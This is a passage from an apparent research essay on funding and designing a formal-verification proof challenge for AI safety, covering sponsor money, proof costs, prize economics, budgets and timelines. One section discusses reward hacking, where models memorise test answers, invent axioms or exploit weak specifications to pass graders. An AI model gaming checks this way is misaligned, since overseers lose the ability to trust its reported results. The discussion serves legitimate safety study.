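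None of these commitments is specifically for formal verification. Most of the security money pays for finding and patching flaws, which Ammann at ARIA considers a losing strategy. OpenAI's first credit recipients include Trail of Bits and others who look for vulnerabilities. The best fit for proofs is the $35 million fund described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the fund's grants will cover patching, automation and designs that close off whole classes of attack. A verified parser is one such design, so a team that wanted to build one would have a reasonable case for credits, but it would still have to find money for salaries.

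The main example for alignment is OpenAI's contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, to a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). This is roughly a fifth of the fund's £27 million. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million, and their subjects include cryptography, computational complexity and game theory. OpenAI has no influence over which projects the institute selects. UK AISI lists Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS among the other backers. A proof challenge could use the same arrangement, with companies paying and a public body setting the rules, which would address some of the conflicts of interest. But applications to this fund have closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

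Two other kinds of money shouldn't count as contributions. Companies pay to verify their own products, as Microsoft did when it put EverParse code into Azure, and outsiders benefit only if they can use the resulting tools. Investors also buy shares in start-ups that sell formal reasoning. Harmonic announced a $120 million funding round in November 2025, and Axiom announced a $64 million round that autumn. Each round is several times the size of the $10 million olympiad prize. But the investors expect a return, so these rounds are evidence of a market for machine-checked reasoning, not of willingness to fund a public competition.

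### What in-house work suggests about the price of a proof

The companies' research gives a rough idea of what entrants would have to spend. In July 2026, Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* how one of its models and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in model usage.

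In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof's 17 million lines of Lean as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

| Work | Cost of models or computing | Who or what checks the result |
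|---|---|---|
| CryptoProver's proofs for Signal's library | $467 | Proof checker |
| Nvidia's six olympiad proofs | About $14,400, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour | Human graders |
| The attack on HAWK | About $100,000 | Cryptographers |
| The Riemann hypothesis | No public figure | Lean |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of more than 200. CryptoProver started with a specification, existing code and a library of facts, and had to supply the proof. For HAWK, nobody knew whether there was anything to find. A challenge in which the organiser fixes the specifications, as Vero's did, is much closer to the lower end of that cost range. But ARIA's allowance of up to £200,000 per team for each eight-week cycle doesn't look excessive for a team attempting something new.

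For the Riemann hypothesis, the public facts allow only an estimate of what it would cost to write the proof down. Anthropic's price for Claude Mythos Preview, its model for Project Glasswing, is $125 per million output tokens. Assuming ten tokens per line, the 17 million lines would cost

$$17 \text{ million} \times 10 \times \frac{\$125}{1 \text{ million}} \approx \$21{,}000.$$

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who checked the result independently, also confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines. At the same price, that version would cost $95 to write. The length of a finished proof is therefore a poor measure of what it cost to find, because nearly all the money goes on failed attempts and other work that never appears in the final version.

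Published costs also come from searches that succeeded. If a search costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected spending per success is $c/p$. If only one in five searches like the HAWK one succeeded, each success would cost $500,000 on average. The usage figures also leave out salaries, and an expert guided the model in the work on both HAWK and the Riemann hypothesis.

Proofs save money on checking. Zhang and colleagues tested two coding agents whose model fees were only $222 and $120, but each agent needed a person-week of expert checking, which probably cost more than ten times as much. If each attempt costs $c$ in model fees and $h$ in human checking, and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost per success is $(c+h)/p$, so checking adds more to that cost when the model is less reliable. A proof checker brings $h$ close to zero once someone has written the specification.

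### Would companies pay for a better training signal?

The most interesting argument for expecting companies to back a challenge is that reliable checking that takes little compute is also valuable for training AI. Dalrymple made this argument in his interview with ARIA, saying that frontier companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their next models on, and that a small trusted proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to "reward hack".

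Reward hacking can happen when developers train a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For programming tasks, the grader usually runs tests. If $S(x, P(x))$ means that program $P$ gives an acceptable output on input $x$, the two kinds of reward are

$$R_{\text{test}} = 1 \iff S(x_i, P(x_i)) \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

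$$R_{\text{proof}} = 1 \iff \text{the checker accepts a proof that } S(x, P(x)) \text{ for all } x.$$

A program that has memorised the answers to the $n$ tests earns the first reward but not the second. Tests can also miss an accidental mistake. If a program fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss the fault with probability $(1 - 10^{-6})^{1000}$, or about 99.9%. Automatic checks missed the coding agents' faulty patches in the same way, and a company that trained on those checks would reward its model for bad patches.

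Companies' behaviour gives the argument some support. Nvidia put data and techniques from its olympiad entry into a model it released, so it found a competition useful for training. Anthropic's work in Lean shows that at least one leading company has a use for machine-checked proofs.

A model can still game this signal. Under pressure to score well, it will tend to invent axioms, as CryptoProver's early version did, or exploit a weak specification. A company would therefore value a challenge more for its well-written specifications than for its checker, since Lean is already free.

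A bigger problem is that companies could get this training material without paying. ARIA plans to release its toolkit as open source so that AI companies can use it to improve formal reasoning. A public challenge would probably also publish its specifications and winning proofs, and companies that had contributed nothing could train on them. Each company would then prefer that a rival paid. Sponsors could get early access in return for their money, but that would give their own teams an unfair advantage. It would also show them the problems in advance, and Nvidia's result was valuable because its problems were hidden. The training argument is therefore a good reason to expect companies to enter, or to offer credits that cost them relatively little, but I think it is a weak reason to expect a large cash purse.

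It also isn't clear that paying for this signal would favour safety. $R_{\text{proof}}$ measures only whether a program meets its specification, not whether the model is honest or would behave well when nobody has written a specification. It trains skill at reasoning about programs, which attackers can also use. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. Dalrymple's decision to cancel the £18 million award adds to the doubt, because he expected companies to develop most of the capabilities he needed without his money.

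Dalrymple calls the arrangement a "win-win", since models that are better at proofs would make ARIA's tools more useful for checking AI's work. If models learn to cheat because training rewards cheating, a reward that is harder to cheat might also produce models that cheat less elsewhere. A company could test this by training two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, one graded by tests and the other by proofs, and comparing how often each exploits a flawed grader on unrelated work. If the copy trained with proofs did so less often, the safety argument for company money would be much stronger. Without that evidence, a sponsor who cares mainly about safety would do better to pay for specifications that companies have little commercial reason to write, such as limits on what an AI agent can do to the computer it runs on.

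## What a challenge would cost: a budget worked through

Prizes are only one of the costs of a proof challenge, and in a small challenge they may not even be the largest. The total budget is

$$B = V + ns + nk + W + J + A + D,$$

where

- $V$ is the purse;
- $n$ is the number of teams, each of which gets a stipend $s$ and computing worth $k$;
- $W$ is the cost of writing specifications and test problems;
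- $J$ is judging and red-teaming;
- $A$ is administration;
- $D$ is help with getting the results adopted.

Sums below are in US dollars unless marked otherwise, converted at $1.34 to the pound and not adjusted for inflation.

### What drives each cost when the entries are proofs

Most of the money pays for specialists, and Ammann's recent cybersecurity call at ARIA gives an idea of what they cost. A typical blue team has three people for 15 months and receives about £3 million, including up to £1.4 million for computing. The other £1.6 million covers 3.75 person-years, or about £430,000 ($570,000) per person-year including all overheads. Universities usually pay less, so the estimates below use $500,000 per person-year, or $10,000 a week.

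Checking a proof takes almost no specialist time. If one entry takes ten hours to check on a machine that rents for $3 an hour, an organiser could check more than 300 entries for the price of one specialist's week.

People have to judge whether a specification is right. The nearest measured example is the patch review by Zhang and colleagues, in which experts took two person-weeks to review 110 AI-written patches. At $10,000 per person-week, that is about $180 a patch. Reviewing 20,000 entries with the same care would cost $3.6 million, so an organiser can afford it only for the leading teams.

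The cost therefore depends on who writes the specifications. If the organiser writes one for each problem, it costs the same whether five teams attempt the problem or 500. If each team writes its own, as ARIA's blue teams do, someone has to review them all. If writing a specification takes three weeks and reviewing one takes a week, the organiser saves money by writing the specification itself whenever more than three teams attempt the problem.

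Even if a proof is valid, a red team still needs to look for attacks that the specification and its assumptions missed. ARIA budgets about £2.5 million for attacking the work of three to five blue teams, or 17% to 28% of what it would pay those teams to build and verify their systems.

Computing costs depend on how often attempts fail, and that depends on the proof language. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf AI models wrote verified programs for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, which leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, and for 27% of those in Lean. If every attempt cost the same, a success in Lean would cost about three times as much. Current models do better than those of 2025, and the two sets of problems may not have been equally hard. But an organiser who insists on Lean because its trusted checker is small should expect some extra computing cost.

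Administrative costs are difficult to estimate because sponsors seldom publish them. The clearest breakdown is for DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, in which driverless cars had to handle city traffic. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011) reports a budget of $24 million, including $3.5 million in prizes and $12 million in seed funding for teams, which leaves $8.5 million for running the competition. DARPA therefore budgeted 55 cents in running costs for every dollar meant for teams, far less than in its Cyber Grand Challenge.

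Running costs can also be missing from a sponsor's accounts because someone else paid them. NASA put up the $2 million purse for a lunar lander competition that ran from 2006 to 2009, and the X Prize Foundation administered it at no cost to the agency.

### The smallest purse that makes entering worthwhile

Suppose that $n$ equally good teams are deciding whether to enter a winner-takes-all contest. Each would spend $c$ and receive a stipend $s$. The chance that anyone reaches the target is $q$, so each team wins with probability $q/n$. A team that cares only about its average return will enter if

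$$\frac{q}{n}V + s \ge c, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad V \ge \frac{n(c-s)}{q}.$$

The table applies this to seven teams that would each spend $2 million.

| Stipend per team | Chance that anyone succeeds | Break-even purse | Expected outlay | Most the sponsor could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $14 million | $14 million | $14 million |
| $1.5 million | 100% | $3.5 million | $14 million | $14 million |
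| None | 25% | $56 million | $14 million | $56 million |

The expected outlay is the same in every row because

$$ns + qV = ns + n(c-s) = nc.$$

On average, then, the sponsor pays for the work of all seven teams, including the six that lose. In this model, a conditional prize moves the risk of failure to the teams, who want a bigger purse in return, so the research is no cheaper. The sponsor also has to set more money aside. A US federal agency offering the $56 million prize would need the full amount in place before announcing it, although it would expect to pay only a quarter of it.

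The sponsor and the teams may also disagree about the odds. If the teams think the chance of success is 25% but it is really 50%, the $56 million purse will cost the sponsor $28 million on average. Stipends reduce that cost. With $1.5 million for each team, the break-even purse at 25% is $14 million, and the sponsor spends an average of $17.5 million at the true odds, of which $10.5 million is stipends and $7 million is prize money.

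Real teams are often short of cash. A university group without $2 million can't enter, however large the purse. If it could raise the money from investors who wanted 20% a year for two years, its cost would rise to $2.88 million and the break-even purse to $20.2 million. With the $1.5 million stipend, each team would have to raise only $0.5 million. The break-even purse would fall to $5.0 million and the total outlay would be $15.5 million, so paying teams early would save the sponsor $4.6 million.

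Dislike of risk has a bigger effect. Suppose that someone is certain to win, that each team has money $w$, and that it values every doubling of its money equally. Its satisfaction then grows with the logarithm of what it has, and the break-even purse becomes

$$V \ge \frac{w^n}{(w-c+s)^{n-1}} - (w-c+s).$$

Seven teams with $10 million each would want a purse of $30.1 million without stipends, more than twice as much as before. With stipends of $1.5 million each, they would enter for a purse of $4.1 million, and the total outlay would be $14.6 million. Teams with only $4 million each would want a purse of $254 million without stipends, because a loss would cost them half their money. With stipends, they would enter for a purse of $5.4 million.

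Something must be missing from this model, because actual prizes are much smaller than it implies. Kay reports that some experts recommend a purse of a quarter to a third of the expected cost of reaching the goal. When the work costs $2 million, that is $0.5 million to $0.67 million, not $14 million. Teams can also gain knowledge, reputation and later contracts. If these are worth $b$ to each team, the condition becomes

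$$V \ge \frac{n(c-s-b)}{q}.$$

With seven teams, no stipends and certain success, the experts' rule works only if $b$ is about 95% of what a team spends. A sponsor who follows the rule is therefore assuming that teams have reasons to do the work besides the sponsor's money.

### What prizes have drawn in practice

There is little good evidence on whether that bet succeeds. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) reports finding only one study that tried to establish whether prizes announced in advance for a set goal cause more innovation. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes as its business and so has reason to be optimistic about them, also reports a lack of robust evidence.

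That one study is *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011). It covers the Royal Agricultural Society of England's prizes for farm machinery from 1839 to 1939, which drew 15,032 entries and led to 1,986 awards. Because the society announced its prizes a year ahead, the researchers could compare how entries and patents in 12 kinds of machinery changed with the prizes on offer.

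Prize money had a weak effect on entries. Doubling the total for one kind of machinery brought in about 7% more entries. If that rate held at any scale, the society would have needed roughly a thousand times as much prize money to double its entries. Offering more prizes worked better than offering bigger ones. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same drew 23% more entries. Raising the value of the prizes without adding more was associated with slightly fewer entries. Each extra medal, which cost the society very little, was associated with 12% more.

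It is less certain that the prizes produced more inventions. Brunt and colleagues found no reliable effect on the number of patents over the whole century, but they did find one for 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. Those years give the best test, because the society couldn't favour fields that were already booming. Each extra medal was associated with 8% more patents, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. The increase didn't appear to come simply from inventors switching from other kinds of machinery.

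These inventors had products to sell, and a medal was excellent advertising. The average cash prize was about a third of the price of one winning machine. A medal would probably help a team less if its work had no obvious buyer.

Judging was expensive for the society, whose field trials cost £2,000 a year by 1878. It gave roughly five to ten awards a year in that period, with an average cash prize of about £50, so the trials probably cost at least four times as much as the prizes. Brunt and colleagues cite this expense as a major reason the society cut back its competitions. A proof challenge could avoid most of it if the organiser settled the specifications first.

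DARPA's driverless-vehicle competitions also show that more prize money doesn't always attract more applicants. Kay counts 104 applicants for a $1 million prize in 2004, 195 for $2 million in 2005 and 89 for $3.5 million in 2007. The 2007 course ran through city traffic instead of desert, so the difficulty changed as well as the money. In 2004 no vehicle got further than nine miles along the 142-mile course, according to Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation*, and DARPA kept its $1 million. Nearly twice as many teams applied the next year, so a public failure does not necessarily deter entrants.

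Advocates of prizes most often cite the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft to an altitude of 100 km twice within two weeks. XPRIZE, which organised the competition, reports in *Launching A Brand New $2 Billion Private Space Industry* that the 26 teams together invested more than $100 million. The popular claim that a prize draws ten dollars of private money for every dollar offered comes from this figure.

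Kay reports that the winner, Scaled Composites, spent about $30 million. If all 26 teams together spent about $100 million, the other 25 spent $2.8 million each on average. Only three teams made any test flights, and only the winner attempted the prize flights. The prize therefore failed to attract serious effort from most of the teams that signed up, so a sponsor should count working entries instead of registrations.

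NASA's lunar lander competition did better on this measure, since most of its 12 teams flew something. The teams together spent an estimated $20 million competing for $2 million, and nobody won in the first two years. Masten Space Systems, one of the two winners, spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million.

Kudymowa and colleagues' best guess is that a large prize draws $2 to $10 of private money for each dollar of prize money, but they had not checked the figures behind it. A high ratio isn't necessarily good. Challenge Works summarises a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, in which teams racing for the same reward duplicate one another's work and keep useful findings secret. Together they can spend more than the solution is worth. In the Ansari X Prize, 23 of the 26 teams never flew anything, and some of the money they spent would probably have done more good elsewhere.

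Most of the prizes with high ratios were for technology that had a commercial market. Scaled Composites, for example, later signed a $250 million contract to build spacecraft for Virgin Galactic. A company that verifies a widely used network component might find customers too, but it is harder to see who would pay for a proof that limits what an AI agent can do. For safety targets with no obvious buyer, a sponsor should assume $b$ is small and plan to pay most of the teams' costs.

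### Three budgets

The table gives budgets for three kinds of challenge, in millions of dollars. All the entries are estimates.

| Cost | Proof leaderboard | Blue teams and a red team | National challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | 1.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Stipends | 0 | 9.4 | 30.5 |
| Computing | 0.3 | 9.4 | 16.1 |
| Specifications and test problems | 1.8 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Judging and red-teaming | 0.2 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
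| Administration | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Help with adoption | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **4.0** | **28.0** | **83.0** |

The administration and adoption figures are the least certain because so few sponsors have published theirs. As a rough check, DARPA's Urban Challenge had running costs of 55 cents for every dollar that went to teams, compared with 31 cents in the blue-team budget and 35 cents in the national budget. At DARPA's ratio, the totals would rise to about $33 million for the blue-team budget and $95 million for the national one.

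### A proof leaderboard for about $4 million

This would be a one-year online competition with fixed, hidden problems, much like the mathematical olympiad prize but with proofs instead of numerical answers. The organiser would spend three weeks on each of 60 specifications, which allows time to write a reference solution and have someone else look for loopholes. Fifty teams would get $5,000 each in model credits, enough for about ten runs like CryptoProver's on Signal's library. Another $50,000 would pay for checking entries. Experts would spend 20 weeks reading the leading entries and investigating complaints.

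The time needed for each specification affects the total most. At one week each, the challenge would cost $2.8 million, and at six weeks each, $5.8 million. Doubling the prize money would add only $1 million. One week may be possible, since Microsoft's engineers averaged about half a week for each kind of network message. But those messages had a lot in common. Specifications for a competition might take longer because the problems must be varied and a single loophole could decide who wins.

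A $1 million purse would not pay for much work by itself. If 50 serious teams shared it equally, each would get $20,000, enough for two weeks of a specialist's time. With as many entrants as the last olympiad round, each would get about $250. The leaderboard would suit people who already have a proof-writing system and want to test it, but the prize would be too small to expect anyone to build one from scratch.

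The challenge could establish which AI systems are best at writing code that meets a given specification, and anyone could recheck the result. Much of the year-to-year progress would probably come from better general-purpose models, as it did in the olympiad prize. A baseline entry from the organiser would show how much the teams had added. The leaderboard could not show that the specifications matched what users need or that the programs would survive a real attack.

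### Funded blue teams and a red team for about $28 million

In this budget, five teams of three would work for 15 months in eight-week cycles, as in ARIA's call. Each team would get $1.9 million for staff and $1.9 million for computing. The total of $3.8 million (£2.8 million) per team is within ARIA's range. Independent specialists would spend three person-years reviewing the specifications. Each team would also earn a $500,000 bonus if its main component met a fixed specification and withstood repeated attack. If no team earned the bonus, the total budget would fall to $25.5 million.

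The number of teams affects the total cost most. Each team adds about $4.6 million, including its bonus and a share of the specification work, so the challenge would cost $18.9 million with three teams and $32.6 million with six.

The price of computing affects the total most. The budget uses ARIA's upper estimate of £200,000 per team per cycle, enough for about 570 runs like CryptoProver's. At a quarter of that rate, the total would be $21 million. Nobody yet knows how much computing a good team can use, so a sponsor could fund it one cycle at a time and move any unspent money to specifications.

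The result would be a few pieces of working software with public proofs and a record of how they stood up to skilled attackers. It would not be a ranking, because the teams would be working on different targets. The record could also be weaker than it looked. Suppose that a component has a flaw that the red team would find 30% of the time in a week of trying. One attack would miss it 70% of the time. Seven separate attacks on the same component would all miss it only

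$$0.7^7 \approx 8\%$$

of the time. ARIA's teams choose a new target each cycle, so an earlier component might face only one attack. A sponsor that wants strong evidence should have the red team keep attacking finished components while the blue teams move on.

### A national challenge for $55 million to $100 million

The largest budget is for a three-year challenge about an AI system that acts in the world, such as a controller for part of a power grid. Eight teams would get $1 million each for the first year, including computing. Five would then go on to a two-year final. Kudymowa and colleagues found that contestants tend to try harder when there are fewer of them, but a smaller field is less likely to produce an outstanding solution. Narrowing the field from eight teams to five is a way to get some of both advantages.

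Each finalist would employ six people for two years, at a cost of $6 million, and receive a stipend of $4.5 million. The sponsor would provide computing at ARIA's upper rate for 12 cycles. If the teams put the chance that anyone succeeds at 50%, the break-even purse is

$$V = \frac{5 \times (6.0 - 4.5)}{0.5} = \$15 \text{ million}.$$

The sum to set aside depends most on the assumed 50% chance that someone succeeds. If the teams put the chance at 25%, the purse would have to be $30 million and the total $98 million. If they were certain that someone would succeed, a $7.5 million purse would be enough and the total would be $75.5 million. As the break-even formula implies, if the sponsor agreed with the teams about the odds, its expected spending would be $75.5 million in every case.

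Computing has the largest effect on expected spending. At a quarter of ARIA's rate, computing would cost $4 million instead of $16.1 million. If nobody won the purse either, the whole challenge would cost about $56 million. The central estimate of $83 million is about 30% more than DARPA budgeted for the first three years of HACMS, without adjusting for more than a decade of inflation.

Specifications and test problems would take 16 person-years, because the organiser would need a mathematical model of the grid as well as a definition of safety. It would also have to find out how often the model is wrong. Suppose that a sponsor wants a 95% guarantee over 1,000 steps. The model's error rate must then be below about 0.005% per step. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly

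$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{0.00005} \approx 60{,}000$$

independent test steps without a single error. A simulator could run that many in minutes, but if it used the same model, it would share the model's mistakes. The tests would have to use real equipment, and if that equipment were slow or expensive to run, $8 million could easily be too little.

A successful challenge could establish that a particular AI-designed controller keeps a particular system within safe limits, under assumptions that outsiders had tested. That would be much closer to guaranteed safe AI than a verified parser is, but it would not prove that a general AI model is safe.

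## How long a challenge would take, and how to set a target that lasts

A sponsor who began raising money in January 2027 could have results from a proof leaderboard by the end of October 2028, from funded blue teams by March 2029, and from a national challenge by March 2032. These dates assume the three designs budgeted above. The durations, in months, are estimates based on comparable earlier challenges where they exist.

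| Stage | Proof leaderboard | Blue teams and a red team | National challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the money | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Writing and testing specifications before opening | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Qualification or selection of teams | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Building and practice rounds | 6 | 13 | 21 |
| Final and judging | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total to a result** | **22** | **27** | **63** |
| Adoption | 3 | 12 | 12 |
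| **Total with adoption** | **25** | **39** | **75** |

The time needed to raise money is the least certain, because sponsors rarely say when they started fundraising. ARIA gave applicants for its £18 million award just over three months to find £3.6 million in matching funds. The AI for Math Fund took 15 months to grow from $9.2 million to $31.5 million. A national challenge would cost more than twice as much, so 15 months is realistic only if a government or a very large donor backs it.

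If each specification takes one person three weeks, six people could write the leaderboard's 60 specifications in about seven months. The national challenge needs 16 person-years of specification writing, or two years for a team of eight, but the second year can overlap with qualification. Blue teams write their own specifications, so their organiser mainly has to prepare the rules and the threat model.

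ARIA allowed a little over three months between opening its cybersecurity call and starting the work. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took roughly a year to reach its semifinal and another year, with three practice rounds, to reach the final, which lasted six days. Judging can take longer than the final did. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge left almost seven weeks between its deadline and its results workshop. For adoption, the table uses the 12 months that ARIA gives its teams to start deploying their software, so widespread use would come later.

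The easiest way to save time is to start writing specifications before all the money has arrived. For the leaderboard, this would save three months and put about $0.8 million of specialists' time at risk.

### When AI passes the target before the final

A target can become too easy between when the organiser sets it and the final. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws at the semifinal and 86% a year later. The odds of finding a flaw rose about tenfold, from 0.6 to 6. Better engineering and better rules account for some of that rise, and the problems were different, but a sponsor has to plan for improvement from every source.

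If the odds kept rising tenfold a year, a team that could solve a share $p_0$ of the problems today would, after $t$ years, solve

$$p(t) = \frac{10^t\,p_0}{1 - p_0 + 10^t\,p_0}.$$

If today's systems solve a problem 10% of the time, systems a year from now would solve it 53% of the time, and systems two years from now 92%. To set problems that systems would have an even chance of solving in two years, the organiser would need ones that today's systems solve only 1% of the time.

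An organiser can't reliably identify such problems, because a trial in which every attempt failed would hardly distinguish a well-chosen target from one that is far too hard. On a trial set of 60 problems, a system with a 1% success rate would solve none 55% of the time. A system with a 0.1% success rate would solve none 94% of the time, and two years later it would still solve only about 9% of the problems.

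Progress also comes in jumps. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a nonprofit, offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems, and only one had been solved by the summer of 2026. AI then solved two within eleven weeks. The first result, covered in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), shows that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining problems on 1 September, and its agents had the Navier–Stokes answer in 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). If the model's developers could not predict its abilities a week ahead, an organiser should not rely on a two-year forecast.

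ARIA's cancelled award was vulnerable because it would have paid a team to give AI a general ability that commercial models were already acquiring. A verified SSH server would be useful no matter who built it or how easy it had become to build. A sponsor is therefore safer asking for software that people need than for a demonstration that AI can do something new.

The olympiad prize kept the same threshold for three rounds by making the problems harder and restricting the hardware. Commercial models had passed that threshold by 2025, so it remained a challenge only for small, open systems, which suited a prize meant to improve them. A safety sponsor probably wants to know what anyone can prove, but with the same limits it would learn only what a team can prove on one graphics processor.

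### Keeping the target useful

The organiser could raise the threshold each round by a formula published at the start. Suppose that a simple baseline system, running the best model on general sale, solves a share $b$ of the problems. The rules could require the winner to solve half of the rest:

$$T = b + \frac{1-b}{2}.$$

With a baseline of 60%, the threshold would be 80%, and with a baseline of 90%, it would be 95%. The prize would pay for what a team adds to the available models. Teams would not know the exact threshold in advance, but a fixed formula would stop the sponsor from raising it just to avoid paying. The method stops working once the baseline solves nearly everything, because a few lucky successes would decide the prize.

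Writing the hidden problems late also lets the organiser match them to current abilities. But to write 60 specifications in the last three months, the leaderboard would need about 14 specialists instead of six. The organiser could instead have 120 written over a longer period, then choose the final 60 just before the event, using the baseline to discard the easy ones. The extra 60 would cost about $1.8 million, nearly half of the leaderboard's budget.

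Scoring on cost or size has no natural ceiling, so the competition can continue after every team has verified everything. But size is easy to inflate, as the two versions of the Riemann hypothesis proof show, so the rules should never reward a long proof. They could instead count how many functions a team has verified in an existing, widely used program. Cost is a better tie-breaker if everyone pays the same prices. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and millions of dollars of computing. That is several times what ARIA allows one team to spend in an eight-week cycle. Unless the rules limit spending or the score includes it, a large company could outspend every other entrant in a few days. An unreleased model has no list price, so the organiser would have to measure its processor-hours or exclude the model.

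Short sprints leave less time for the models to change. *Specula* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write formal specifications of existing system software and check the code's design against them. The system began as a hackathon entry for a 2025 challenge run by the foundation behind TLA+, a language for specifying software systems, and its developers kept working on it. This suggests that a sprint can start a longer project, though one example can't show how often that happens. A sponsor could hold sprints every six months with new problems, and the software track would lose little. Sprints would not suit a power grid, because building and testing the world model takes longer than a sprint would last.

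The sponsor should also keep a right to cancel on fixed dates. Suppose that each of $n$ teams spends $c_1$ before the review date and $c_2$ after it, with no stipend, and that the sponsor cancels with probability $x$. If teams get nothing when it cancels, the break-even purse becomes

$$V = \frac{n}{q}\left(c_2 + \frac{c_1}{1-x}\right),$$

where $q$ is again the chance that anyone succeeds. For seven teams spending $1 million in each period, with certain success and a 20% risk of cancellation, that is $15.75 million. If the sponsor promises to refund the first $1 million, the purse falls to $14 million. Its expected spending is $12.6 million either way, so the refund costs the sponsor nothing on average and protects teams that could not absorb the loss.

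A software challenge would probably work best if the organizers chose the problems late, tied the threshold to a baseline and used cost as a tie-breaker. A physical challenge has fewer options, because nobody can rewrite its world model in the last three months. It depends much more on choosing a useful system and reviewing the target on schedule.

### Targets nobody can reach

An organiser that tries too hard to stay ahead of AI may set a target that no team reaches. Every vehicle failed in DARPA's 2004 desert race, but the distance each one covered at least showed what to improve. An unfinished proof gives no such measurement, and a server with 95% of its proof obligations proved may still have a fatal flaw in the other 5%.

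A challenge should therefore divide its target into parts that are useful by themselves, as ARIA's SSH example does. If every team stops after the login code, the sponsor still gets something useful.

Some specifications are impossible to meet because they contradict themselves or ask for something no program can do. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which the institute approved in 2018, allows a resolution of Navier–Stokes or P versus NP to win in either direction. OpenAI's result was a disproof. For the other problems, a counterexample that only forces a reformulation may earn a small award from separate funds. A proof challenge could similarly pay a modest sum for a machine-checked proof that a specification is unachievable, which would give teams a reason to report bad specifications early.

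An expiry date also matters, because an open-ended prize ties up money that could pay for other work, and the sponsor may not learn for decades whether the target was difficult or hopeless. If nobody has won by the deadline, the rules could let the sponsor award part of the prize money to the teams with the most useful verified components.

### Whether anyone can write the specification

The most serious objection to a provable AI safety challenge is that the proofs may give little assurance of real-world safety. A proof covers only what is in the specification and the world model, and it may be impossible to write or validate either well enough for a general AI system.

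Part of this problem already affects ordinary software. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of the 2 or remove both. Either program could be proved to meet its specification, and only the user knows which one is right. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains that the usual verification tools establish that a program meets its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what someone wanted.

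Better AI has made this problem more prominent. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents improve at code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning informal intentions into the right specification. *AuXSpec*, published in November 2026, still treats whether AI-written specifications are faithful as a central question.

For software, tests provide a partial answer. Take a set of inputs $i$ with outputs $o$ that people know to be correct. A specification $S$ is sound on this set if it accepts every correct pair. To measure its completeness, change each output to a wrong one, $o'$, and count how many the specification rejects:

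$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{number of wrong outputs } o' \text{ that } S \text{ rejects}}{\text{number of wrong outputs tried}}.$$

In one evaluation that Lahiri describes, such checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed. Another system, TiCoder, finds inputs for which several plausible programs give different outputs and prompts the user to pick the right one. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but an organiser could cheaply try the same method on draft specifications.

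These methods work only if someone can recognise a correct output. People can do that for a list of numbers but often can't for a chatbot's advice, so there is no reliable set of correct answers for testing a definition of harm.

The world model raises a further difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately even in principle, and they offer three replies:

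- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable.
- An AI system that could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The reply about uncertainty is correct, but it may leave a guarantee too weak to use. A figure as low as the 37% in the earlier 1,000-step example won't persuade anyone to deploy the system. The argument from dangerous plans is the least convincing. To cause harm, a system needs to predict the results of one chosen plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every situation the system might meet. The system's predictions could also be inside a neural network in a form that no expert can audit. Explicit assumptions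 are an advantage of the approach, but stating them doesn't show that anyone can make them accurate enough.

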